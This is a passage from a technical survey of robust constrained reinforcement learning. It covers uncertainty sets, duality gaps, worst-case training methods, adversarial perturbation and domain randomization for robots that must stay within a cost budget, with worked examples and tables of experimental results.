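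There is little evidence from physical robots. Fan and colleagues ran a small wheeled robot on an indoor track and added random errors of up to 0.1 to its processed camera image and motion readings. It stayed on the track in all five runs, and its average cost was 8%, versus 9% without the errors. In simulation, random errors pushed the cost over budget on four of Liu and colleagues' six tasks, but the two results are hard to compare because an error of 0.1 means something different for each robot. None of these experiments tested constant offsets applied to one sensor at a time, which would be more realistic than random or worst-case errors.

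## Can the budget be enforced for every dynamics in a set?

Ordinary training checks the budget under one set of dynamics, those of the simulator. A designer who suspects that the real floor is more slippery can ask for more: write down all the dynamics that seem possible, and look for a policy that keeps its budget under every one of them. This collection is the uncertainty set, 𝒫, and the resulting problem is a robust CMDP:

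maximize min_{p∈𝒫} J_R(π,p) over policies π, subject to max_{p∈𝒫} J_C(π,p) ≤ d

The reward here is the policy's reward under the dynamics in the set that give the lowest reward, and the cost is its cost under the dynamics in the set that give the highest cost. If that cost is within the budget, the policy also stays within the budget under the real dynamics, provided they are in the set.

### The price of robustness

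Take the robot that divides 100 steps between fast and slow ones, with a budget of two slips. Suppose its designer knows only that a fast step causes a slip with a probability of at most 0.08. For every policy, the worst floor is the one with a slip probability of exactly 0.08, so the solution is the plan found earlier for that floor, with 25 fast steps. It earns 62.5, which is 7.5 less than the plan for a slip probability of 0.05. The robot gives up this reward for robustness in every episode, even if the real slip probability is 0.05.

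If the highest slip probability in the set is u, the budget allows 2/u fast steps and the reward is 50 + 1/u.

| Highest slip probability in the set | Fast steps | Reward | Expected cost if the real probability is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 70 | 2.00 |
| 0.08 | 25 | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 55 | 0.50 |

This problem is unusually easy because the same floor is worst for every policy. Ordinary training in a simulator with that floor solves it. In most problems, the worst dynamics depend on the policy, so training in a single pessimistic simulator is not enough.

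### Which dynamics belong in the set?

Theorists usually define the set as a ball of all dynamics whose next-state probabilities lie within some distance ρ of the simulator's at every state and action. The distance may be total variation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or another measure.

A ball is easy to define but can describe a real problem badly. A total variation ball of radius 0.03 around the 5% floor lets the slip probability of a fast step reach 8%, as intended. It also allows a 3% slip probability for slow steps, which never cause slips in the simulator. A hundred slow steps then have an expected cost of 3, so no policy can keep a budget of 2. The designer has to define the set so that slow steps remain safe.

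Most methods also need the set to be rectangular. Theorists imagine that an opponent, "nature", picks the dynamics. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can choose the worst dynamics at each state and action, regardless of its choices elsewhere. Suppose the robot spends 50 steps in each of two aisles, and the designer knows that exactly one of them has been waxed. A fast step causes a slip with probability 8% in the waxed aisle and 2% in the other. If the robot takes 20 fast steps in each aisle, it earns 70 and the expected number of slips is 20 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.02 = 2, whichever aisle is waxed. But a rectangular set that lets nature wax either aisle must also let it wax both, which cuts the plan to 25 fast steps in total and the reward to 62.5.

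Designers accept this extra pessimism because it makes the worst case computable. If nature chooses separately everywhere, the worst-case expected cost V(s) from each state satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ · max_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where 𝒫(s,a) contains the possible next-state probabilities for action a in state s. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ, so the guesses converge. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how rectangularity lets the classical algorithms of this kind find optimal policies when there is only a reward to maximize.

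Without such structure, even estimating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. (No known algorithm solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.) Two milder versions of rectangularity keep the calculation feasible. One lets nature choose the transition probabilities separately at each state but not for each action. The other builds all transition probabilities from a few shared factors, and nature varies each factor independently.

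### Training with three altered simulators

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues turned the worst-case recursion into a training method for neural networks. They defined two objectives. The robust constraint objective (RC) maximizes reward under the nominal dynamics while keeping the worst-case cost within budget. The robust return, robust constraint objective (R3C) uses the worst case for both reward and cost.

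During R3C training, the robot acts only in the nominal simulator, but for each action the software also computes the next state in three altered simulators, for example with different pole lengths. One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The algorithm updates both networks using the lowest future reward and the highest future cost estimated across the possible next states. These two estimates may come from different simulators. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises whenever the worst-case cost estimate is over budget.

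Mankowitz and colleagues tested the resulting policies in the same held-out settings as the ordinary ones. They built every version on two standard control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

| What training protects | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary constrained training) | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
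| Cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Reward and cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Protecting the reward alone left the overshoot almost unchanged, so robustness in reward doesn't carry over to cost. Protecting the cost reduced the overshoot by a third to a half with both base algorithms. Similarly, the observation errors that hurt reward most hardly raised the cost.

R3C also had the highest return in the held-out settings, where the ordinary policy loses reward too. This doesn't show that robustness can be had without giving up reward, because that loss would appear in the nominal environment.

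An overshoot of 0.10 is still about as large as the budget on most of the tasks. The overshoot arises partly because the policy is trained for three settings but tested in nine or ten others. Mankowitz and colleagues also attribute it to training that uses only single steps from the altered simulators, never a whole episode, so the robot gets no practice in the states that a longer pole would eventually lead to. Its policy may therefore break the constraint even in the three training settings.

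In other cases the method was too cautious. On the walking task with altered thigh lengths, RC and R3C both kept the cost far below the budget, in both the nominal environment and a held-out one. Rectangularity may be part of the reason, since the update allows the thigh length to change at every step, while a real leg's length is fixed. A variant that averages over the three simulators instead of taking the worst had an overshoot of 0.12 and a return of 723 with D4PG, but it did worse than R3C when the changes were large.

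### Why adjusting a multiplier can fail

RC and R3C adjust λ as ordinary training does, and that procedure relies on strong duality. For a given λ, training searches for the policy with the highest score J_R − λ(J_C − d). The dual value is the minimum of this highest score over all λ ≥ 0. It can't be less than the reward of the best permitted policy, because a permitted policy never scores below its own reward. Strong duality means that the dual value equals the best permitted policy's reward.

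*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for ordinary CMDPs, provided that some policy stays strictly under budget. A plot with each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis shows why. Every point on the straight line between two policies is also achievable, because under fixed dynamics some ordinary policy has the same expected cost and reward as any random choice between the two. The upper edge of the achievable region therefore never falls below a line between two of its points. For each budget, there is a straight line that touches the edge there and never goes below it, and the slope of that line is the right λ.

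In a robust CMDP, the worst-case dynamics depend on the policy and can differ for reward and cost. An ordinary policy that matches a coin toss between two policies under one dynamics may not match it under another. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the frequencies with which policies visit states under their worst-case dynamics can form a non-convex set, so the usual proof of strong duality doesn't apply. That left open whether strong duality could fail.

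The budget can be enforced for every dynamics in a set, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. Their two-state example is retold here with a robot. In the main aisle, the robot earns a reward of 1 per step but blocks people, at a cost of 1 per step. In a side bay, it earns nothing and costs nothing. It starts in the aisle, where it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with some probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot always returns after one step in the bay. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the aisle forever earns 2 and costs 2, which exceeds the budget of 1.9.

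Reward and cost are the same quantity in this example, so under any known dynamics they are equal. But their worst cases are opposites. The worst dynamics for reward are those in which attempts to leave usually succeed, and the worst for cost are those in which they usually fail. If the robot tries to leave with probability x whenever it is in the aisle, then

worst-case reward = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875x)

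worst-case cost = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625x)

The budget requires x to be at least 0.421, which gives a reward of 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, at λ = 27/11 (about 2.45).

| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Score at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.755 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.755 |

With a smaller λ, the robot that never leaves has the highest score. With a larger λ, it is the robot that always tries. No value of λ favours the policy that solves the problem, so a multiplier method can swing between one policy that is over budget and another that earns 16% less than it could. (Ma and colleagues' own figures use a stricter constraint, which no policy can meet. The budget of 1.9 keeps their example and makes it solvable.)

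### Drawing a policy at random

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, close the gap by letting the robot draw one policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. They define the worst-case cost of such a mixture as the average of its policies' worst-case costs. The achievable points then include all those on the straight line between any two policies, and strong duality holds again if some mixture stays strictly under budget.

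In the example, the robot draws the policy "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 and "never leave" otherwise. Its worst-case cost is 0.45 × 1.778 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.9, and its reward is 1.755, the same as the dual value. The robot has to draw a whole policy rather than average the two policies' action probabilities, because trying to leave with probability 0.45 at every step would give a reward of only 1.711.

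The guarantee now applies to the average over draws, which is within budget under all dynamics in the set, but in 55% of episodes the robot follows a policy with an expected cost of 2.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. It stores every policy it finds and draws from them at the end. Finding the best policy for a fixed λ is difficult because the score combines a worst-case reward and a worst-case cost that come from different dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove that the standard approach, which improves the action in each state separately, doesn't work for uncertainty sets in general. It does work for contamination sets, in which the dynamics follow the simulator with probability 1 − R and can be anything with probability R.

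Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that an algorithm can get stuck if it looks for that policy by gradual improvement. In their example, a small change of policy helps the objective under one set of dynamics and hurts the constraint under another. The two effects cancel, so training stops, even though a quite different policy would do much better. They prove that the lost score can be at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)), or about 18.6 for γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step. This can happen even with only two possible dynamics and the correct λ.

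### Searching for the highest achievable reward

Kitamura and colleagues' 2024 method avoids λ altogether. It guesses a reward target y and asks whether any policy can reach the target and keep the budget. For each policy, define

Δ_y(π) = max{ y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d }

which is the larger of its two shortfalls. The target is achievable if some policy has Δ_y(π) ≤ 0. Raising y can only make that harder, so a binary search finds the highest achievable target. This reformulation is the epigraph form of the problem.

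In the two-state example, the reward lies between 0 and 2, so the search first tries y = 1 and then 1.5, both of which are achievable. The next guess, 1.75, fails because the robot could reach that reward only by trying to leave at most 38% of the time, but the budget requires at least 42%. The search then tries 1.625, which is achievable, and keeps halving the interval until it converges to 1.727.

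For each guess, an inner loop takes gradient steps to reduce Δ_y. Each step uses only the gradient of the larger shortfall, so the method never adds two gradients that could cancel. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the method comes within ε of the best policy after a number of worst-case evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments on small random problems with five constraints, it quickly found policies within budget, while multiplier methods failed to in some settings.

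The claim was wrong, and an erratum to the paper withdraws its main result. Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper explains why. The inner loop can also get stuck. They give an example with three states and two possible dynamics in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, yet every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost. If this happens during the binary search, the method may reject an achievable target. Its successes are still reliable, because it computes the worst-case reward and cost of the policy it finds.

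The 2026 paper also proves that the difficulty isn't specific to this algorithm. Even with an (s,a)-rectangular set, finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints. The proof allows many constraints and covers only policies that depend only on the current state. With a single cost budget, deciding whether a permitted policy exists is much easier, because one can minimize the worst-case cost, an unconstrained problem that the classical algorithms can solve, and compare the result with d. Gradient methods also succeed in some special cases, for instance if each policy has only one worst-case dynamics and every state could be the starting state.

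### Correcting one quantity at a time

Ma and colleagues' answer to the duality gap is an algorithm called rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), which also does without λ. At each iteration it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and cost and compares them with the budget and with a reward target. What it does next depends on the result:

- If the cost exceeds the budget by more than a tolerance δ, the update reduces the cost and ignores the reward.
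- If the cost is acceptable but the reward is more than δ below the target, the update increases the reward.
- If both are acceptable, the algorithm saves the policy and resets the target to its reward.

CRPO, an older method, similarly switches between increasing reward and reducing cost, but it doesn't save its best policy, so its final result can depend on where near the cost limit it stops.

Ma and colleagues prove that after T iterations the saved policy's reward is within about 1/√T + c of the best, with problem-dependent constants on both terms, and that its overshoot has a bound of the same form. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two of its dynamics at the same state and action. More training shrinks only the first term. They added the c term after a public discussion of the paper exposed an error in the original proof. They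 also note that ordinary training on the nominal simulator has an error of the same kind, so the theorem by itself gives little reason to prefer RRPO.

In a small grid world, Ma and colleagues trained policies for a floor that might be slippery. CRPO learned the shortest path, which passes close to obstacles, and RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the agent slips. In another task, a car has to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed limit. Both methods learned to reach the goal, but when the experimenters increased gravity by 20%, RRPO's policy broke the speed limit much less. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO did better within the limit than a robust multiplier method. In each test, the designers had planned for the kind of change that was made.

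### A robot that counts its slips

All the methods so far look for a policy that depends only on the current state. Such a policy can be optimal in an ordinary CMDP, but Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that it may not be optimal in a robust one.

In a version of their example, a robot first receives one of two jobs at random. The risky job, which comes up with a probability between 40% and 60%, has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The harmless job has no reward or cost. The robot then drives home either fast, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slowly, with no reward or cost. The budget is 1.

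A robot that remembers its job drives home slowly after the risky job and fast after the harmless one. Its reward and cost are both 1 in every episode, whatever the probability. A robot without memory has to drive fast with some fixed probability f. Its worst-case cost is 0.6 + f, so f can be at most 0.4, and its worst-case reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The loss comes entirely from the uncertainty, because if the probability were known to be 50%, the robot could set f to 0.5 and earn a reward of 1 without memory.

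Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each state and possible remaining budget, it picks the action probabilities that maximize the worst-case future reward while keeping the worst-case future cost within that budget.

The same idea helps the fast-or-slow robot. Instead of planning exactly 25 fast steps, it can go fast until it has slipped twice and then go slow. On a floor with an 8% slip probability, it takes about 25 fast steps on average and earns 62.5, as before. But on the 5% floor it takes about 39 and earns 69.6, almost the full 70. Memory recovers most of the reward lost by planning for the worst case when the floor is less slippery than that, because the slips are evidence of how slippery it is. The robot also never slips more than twice per episode, but it needs a reliable way to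 detect a slip.

If an episode reaches a state from which no action can stay within the remaining budget, the algorithm's policy maximizes reward and ignores cost. This should worry a designer, although Ganguly and Ghosh argue that such states are very unlikely. A safer default would be to minimize further cost.

### How much data does this take?

The late-2025 papers also estimate how many simulated steps a designer needs to come within ε of both the best reward and the budget. For total variation balls, Ganguly and Ghosh prove that it is enough to have a number proportional to

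|S||A|H⁵/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. Halving ε takes four times as much data, and doubling the episode length takes 32 times as much. Robust problems without constraints have similar bounds, so the constraint adds little to the data requirement. It does add computation, because the algorithm has to consider every possible remaining budget. With several constraints, the number of combinations grows exponentially.

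For KL balls, the bound also contains the factor 1/ζ², where ζ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the simulator. If ζ is 0.001, this factor is a million.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that run indefinitely with a limit on their average cost per step. It reports that its algorithm needs data proportional to 1/ε⁴ if some policy stays under budget with a margin, and 1/ε⁶ otherwise. The algorithm takes gradient steps on the largest of several worst-case quantities. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) show that gradient methods can get stuck on objectives of this type when costs are discounted. That result doesn't directly refute a guarantee for average costs, but it is a reason to recheck the proof.

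These bounds apply to problems with a finite number of states, and Ganguly and Ghosh's also requires a simulator that can start from any state. A robot with a camera has far too many states for |S||A|H⁵ to be useful. Its designers have to use approximations like those of Mankowitz and colleagues, and none of these papers provides a guarantee for them.

### Outside the set

All of these guarantees hold only for dynamics inside the uncertainty set. If the real slip probability is 0.12, the robot with 25 planned fast steps has an expected cost of 3, which is 50% over its budget of 2. The robot that counts its slips still slips at most twice, but only because slow steps are safe on every floor.

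Making the set larger doesn't always help. A KL ball of any radius excludes dynamics that allow an event to which the simulator gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. If the simulator never lets the robot jam against a shelf, no KL ball contains dynamics in which it can. A total variation ball does, but it also contains dynamics in which the robot can jam anywhere. If jams are permanent, a radius of only 0.001 makes the worst-case cost at least the 9.0 calculated earlier for the warehouse robot, whose budget is 1. No policy can meet that budget for every dynamics in the set, so the designer has to specify where jams are possible.

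Mankowitz and colleagues also chose their uncertainty sets by hand, arguing that engineers often know which properties of a machine are likely to vary. That knowledge covers wear, load and friction better than unexpected faults. A set of dynamics also leaves out changes to anything else, such as a miscalibrated speed sensor or a new rule about pedestrian lanes.

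## Does training against an adversary that alters dynamics or actions help?

Designers who don't know which dynamics would be worst for a policy can train a second learner, the adversary, to search for them. The adversary controls part of the environment, within a limit, and training alternates between the two. First, the policy and its multiplier λ learn from episodes that include the adversary's interference, while the adversary stays fixed. Then the policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to make the episodes go worse for it. After many rounds, the policy should stay within its budget whatever the adversary does.

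An adversary can interfere in several ways:

- It pushes the robot's body, up to some maximum force.
- It replaces the policy's action with its own in a random share β of steps. The probability of reaching state s′ is then (1−β)·p(s′|s,a) + β·p(s′|s,a′), where a′ is the adversary's action.
- It chooses the next-state probabilities directly, within some distance of the simulator's.

Let p_φ be the dynamics under an adversary with parameters φ. If a policy π satisfies J_C(π,p_φ) ≤ d for every permitted φ, it meets the constraint of a robust CMDP whose uncertainty set consists of all the dynamics the adversary can produce. Unlike with R3C, the designer doesn't have to pick a few altered simulators by hand. But if the adversary fails to find the most harmful interference during training, the policy doesn't learn to withstand it.

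### Adversaries that only reduce reward

The scheme comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which set up training as a zero-sum game in which the adversary loses whatever the policy gains. Tessler and colleagues' 2019 work on action-robust reinforcement learning had the adversary replace the policy's actions instead of applying forces. Both dealt only with reward and included no cost or budget. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the policy's.

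Such an adversary can miss the dynamics that cause constraint violations. Suppose the warehouse robot with the speed limit of 1.5 metres per second has a motor setting that gives 1.48 when nothing pushes it, and the adversary can change the speed by 0.1 in either direction. A forward push gives 1.58, which breaks the limit in every step but raises the reward, while a backward push gives 1.38, which lowers the reward and stays within the limit. An adversary that minimizes reward therefore always pushes backward. The policy may then learn to use more power to get back to 1.48. If it can't measure its own speed, this training will cause it to break the limit by driving at 1.58 once the pushing stops.

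Having the adversary minimize the combined score J_R − λJ_C fixes this problem only if λ is large enough. Suppose each step earns a reward equal to the speed and each violation adds 1 to J_C. A backward push then gives a score of 1.38 per step, and a forward push gives 1.58 − λ, so the adversary pushes forward only if λ is above 0.2. If λ is lower, no violations occur in training, and λ falls further. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) point out more generally, in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, that the worst adversary for reward need not be the worst for the constraint, so a single adversary with a combined objective can fail.

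### The robust Lagrangian

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) encountered this problem earlier in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, which computes the worst dynamics exactly instead of learning them. They derived one worst case for reward and another for cost. Since a robot can follow only one trajectory at a time, they let the designer choose which of the two to train on. They tested the method on a stock-keeping problem but reported only returns, so the test doesn't show whether the constraint held.

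Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses the dynamics that minimize the combined score, which he calls the robust Lagrangian. One version computes these dynamics exactly at every step. The other trains an adversary network p_φ that starts as a copy of the estimated dynamics p̂ and changes gradually. Let R_t and C_t be the discounted reward and cost from step t to the end of the episode. The adversarial version makes four updates, with step sizes η and η′:

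θ ← θ + η (R_t − λC_t) ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

λ ← λ + η′ (C_t − d)

φ ← φ − η [ (R_{t+1} − λC_{t+1}) ∇log p_φ(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) + λ_φ ∇D ]

λ_φ ← λ_φ + η′ ( ‖p_φ − p̂‖₁ − α(s_t,a_t) )

The first update changes the policy's parameters θ to make actions with good consequences more likely, and the second is the usual multiplier update. The third makes next states with bad consequences more likely. D is the average amount by which the adversary exceeds its limit α in a random sample of states, and λ_φ is the adversary's own multiplier, which rises when the adversary moves too far from p̂. All states share one λ_φ, so the adversary could in principle exceed its limit in some of them, though Bossens reports that the limits held in practice.

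The limit depends on how much data the designer has:

α(s,a) = √( (2/n) · ln(2^k·|S||A|/δ) )

where n is the number of recorded visits to that state and action, k is the number of possible next states, and δ is the accepted probability that the real dynamics lie outside the set. In a five-by-five grid with four actions, five possible next states and δ = 0.1, a hundred visits give α = 0.46. The distance ‖·‖₁ is twice the total variation, so the adversary may move 23% of the probability to worse cells. With 10,000 visits it may move only 2.3%.

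Bossens tested the methods on an inventory management task with a purchase limit and on two grids where some cells incur a cost. He trained each method 20 times, then changed customer demand or the agent's movement. The table gives the penalized return, which subtracts 500 times the constraint overshoot.

| Test | Learned adversary | Exact robust Lagrangian | Worst case for reward | Worst case for cost | No robustness |
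|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-keeping | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 1, random displacements | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Grid 2, harmful displacements | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

On grid 1, training on the worst case for reward did far worse than training without robustness. Episodes there last at most 200 steps, so its score of −4,826 implies that the agent exceeded its undiscounted budget of about seven by more than nine units on average. With unreliable moves, training on the worst case for cost scored exactly −200 in every run, which indicates that the agent stayed within budget but never reached the goal.

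The learned adversary scored best on grid 1 and was among the top two methods in every test. But the exact calculation did much better at stock-keeping, and using the worst case for cost did better on grid 2, where avoiding costly cells is harder than finding the goal. In the last test, half of all moves fail and send the agent somewhere harmful, which is far outside the small changes allowed by the uncertainty set used for training. Even the best method exceeded its budget there by at least 2.3 units, several times the budget.

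### Lyapunov variants

*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) adds a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory. This function, L(s), is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If it never increases from one step to the next, the system is stable, meaning that a robot that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. The paper proposes treating the increase L(s′) − L(s) as a cost with a budget of zero, or adding the decrease L(s) − L(s′) to the reward.

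Neither version guarantees what a designer would want. Stability requires that L not rise in any step, but a budget limits only the sum of its changes. Without discounting, that sum is the final value of L minus its initial value, so L can rise steeply during an episode as long as it comes back down. The extra rewards add up in the same way. If all episodes end at the same value of L, these rewards don't change the ranking of policies, so they can speed up learning but can't make the best policy safer. Stability also doesn't ensure low cost, because a robot can approach its target steadily and hit someone on the way.

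Russel and colleagues also justify their multiplier with the strong duality theorem for ordinary CMDPs, which doesn't hold for robust ones. Bossens says that the benefits of the Lyapunov rewards had not been shown in practice.

### Altering the data after the episode

An adversary that pushes a real robot during training can cause real damage. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, avoid this by letting the robot run undisturbed and altering the recorded transitions afterwards. If the robot moved from s to s′, the algorithm pretends that it arrived at

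s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ)

where a small network chooses δ separately for each number in the state. One such network looks for changes that lower future reward, and another looks for changes that raise future cost, so neither objective has to stand in for the other. The typical size of δ is 2%. If the robot moved 15 centimetres towards a shelf, the cost estimate might assume 15.3.

The method's uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a given optimal transport cost of the training dynamics. (This cost generalizes the Wasserstein distance.) Queeney and colleagues prove that the worst dynamics in such a set have the same effect as the worst displacements of the recorded next states, so the algorithm doesn't have to search over probability distributions. However, their particular formula for these displacements scales the movement that occurred, so it can't represent a push on a robot that is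 standing still.

They compared this with an adversary that replaces actions, like the one from Tessler and colleagues, retrained to maximize cost. The tests used five simulated tasks with changed bodies or conditions, and a cost budget of 100 over 1,000 steps.

| Training | Test cases within budget | Reward relative to ordinary training | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
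| Altered transitions | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary acts in 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary acts in 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

This is the clearest evidence that training against an adversary that targets cost helps, because all four methods use the same base algorithm and the tests change the environment in ways the adversary did not produce. Policies trained with the 10% adversary and those trained with altered transitions stayed within the cost budget about equally often overall, but the adversary-trained policies did better on the four-legged robot and worse on the other three tasks. Training with the adversary also had the highest training cost on the four-legged robot, because the adversary interfered in every training episode. This added cost hardly matters in a simulator but would matter a great deal when training on hardware.

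### Recent tests that report cost separately

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) trained several methods against an adversary that pushes a simulated robot's torso. The robot has to stay upright in all eleven tasks, and eight of them also set a speed limit. The budget for constraint violations was zero.

| Method | Tasks with an average cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost on any task |
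|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 0 of 11 | 152.87 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2 of 11 | 17.06 |
| PCPO | 2 of 11 | 1.00 |
| Separately trained shield | 7 of 11 | 0.35 |
| JointSAC | 7 of 11 | 0.03 |

(PPO and SAC are standard algorithms for maximizing reward.)

Adding an adversary to a multiplier method is evidently not enough to meet a budget of zero. Many of the violations were small, at about one step per episode or less, but the average of 152.87 seems to come from one much larger violation. The reported spread over five training runs, 341, is almost exactly what would result if one run had broken the speed limit for about 760 steps per episode and the other four hardly ever had. In that case, a designer who trained only once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting that policy.

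JointSAC, the method that Rao and colleagues propose, estimates how close the policy will come to a forbidden state instead of adding up costs. It multiplies this margin by a large constant K and uses the result to cap the value of future reward, so high reward can't make up for a small margin. JointSAC also earned more reward than the shield on ten of the eleven tasks. But Rao and colleagues chose K for each task as the largest value that caused no violations or instability, which favours their method. The experiment shows that JointSAC copes with pushes, but we can't tell how much of that is due to adversarial training because they didn't train the same methods without an adversary.

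Ganguly and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a large fixed one and penalize only the overshoot, so both learners compete over J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d). In a pole-balancing task with λ = 30, the reward approached its maximum of 500 and the cost stayed below the budget of 30, while a version that ignored cost persistently exceeded the budget after about 1,000 episodes. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within the budget. If some policy keeps the budget against every adversary, the best score is at least zero, but λ times the overshoot can still be as large as the reward, which allows an overshoot of up to 500/30, or about 17. They also prove that the average violation shrinks to zero with more training, under assumptions about how well the algorithm learns the dynamics. But their bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it is useless for tasks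 of hundreds of steps.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost in an episode instead of the total. A simulated running robot trained under perturbed dynamics stayed below the limit in a perturbed test and got more reward than the competing methods. The test was fairly easy because its perturbations were smaller than those in training (1.5 against 2.0).

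### How strong should the adversary be?

*Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when the adversary's force limit is very low, training is much the same as without an adversary. An adversary with plenty of force can still attack poorly. *Keep on Going* (2025), which concerns humanoid robots, argues that in a zero-sum game the adversary may stop improving, and the policy then overfits to its weak attacks. It proposes rewarding the adversary for the robot's safety failures as well as for the policy's losses. In constrained training, the cost function already provides a suitable measure of such failures.

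An adversary may also be so strong that no policy can satisfy the constraints. In Queeney and colleagues' tests, an adversary that acts 10% of the time chooses about 100 of the 1,000 actions in an episode. If each of those actions could cause one unit of cost, the adversary alone would use up the budget of 100, however careful the policy was. A single bad action rarely has that effect on a heavy robot, which is presumably why training worked. Rao and colleagues set the force separately for each task, from 2.5 to 30 units, and report that every algorithm violated the constraints frequently under stronger forces. Their near-zero costs therefore apply to roughly the strongest pushes a policy could withstand.

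Training can also fail when the adversary is too strong early on. Bossens found that the exact worst-case methods oscillated during training on grid 1, while training with the gradually changing adversary was much smoother. On grid 2, which has a smaller uncertainty set, all the methods trained about equally smoothly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also restrains the adversary at first and makes the environment harder as the policy improves, but it considers only reward, not constraints.

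### Pushes that no real system produces

Pinto and colleagues observed that applying a force can have the same effect as changing mass or friction. If a robot carries an extra 10 kilograms and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the load acts like a forward push of 20 newtons, which an adversary limited to 20 newtons can imitate. But the adversary can also push just as hard while the robot is cruising or turning, which a real load would not do, and it can change direction at every step to exploit the policy's weaknesses. Guarding against these extra forces reduces the policy's reward. And if the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the load acts like a push of 30 newtons, which is above the adversary's limit and so was never applied in training.

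Some surroundings do react to the policy, though. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into traffic, where an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block it and hesitation may prompt others to close the gap. An adversary that responds to the policy is a reasonable but pessimistic model of those drivers. For conditions that don't react, such as loads, floors and worn motors, a designer could make the adversary choose one change at the start of each episode and keep it. Bossens makes a similar suggestion for future work, which is to use uncertainty sets that require the adversary's changes to be realistic as well as small.

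## Does randomizing the simulator make constraints transfer?

Domain randomization changes the simulator at random, whereas an adversary searches for the changes that hurt a policy most. Before each training episode, the software draws physical parameters such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay from ranges the designer has chosen, and the policy has to handle the result. Designers hope the real robot will behave like one more draw from these ranges. They like the method because it works with any training algorithm and suits simulators that run many robots in parallel.

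Let ξ stand for the parameter values, μ for the distribution they come from and p_ξ for the resulting dynamics. The usual constrained version, as As and colleagues write it, is

maximize E_{ξ∼μ}[ J_R(π,p_ξ) ] over policies π, subject to E_{ξ∼μ}[ J_C(π,p_ξ) ] ≤ d

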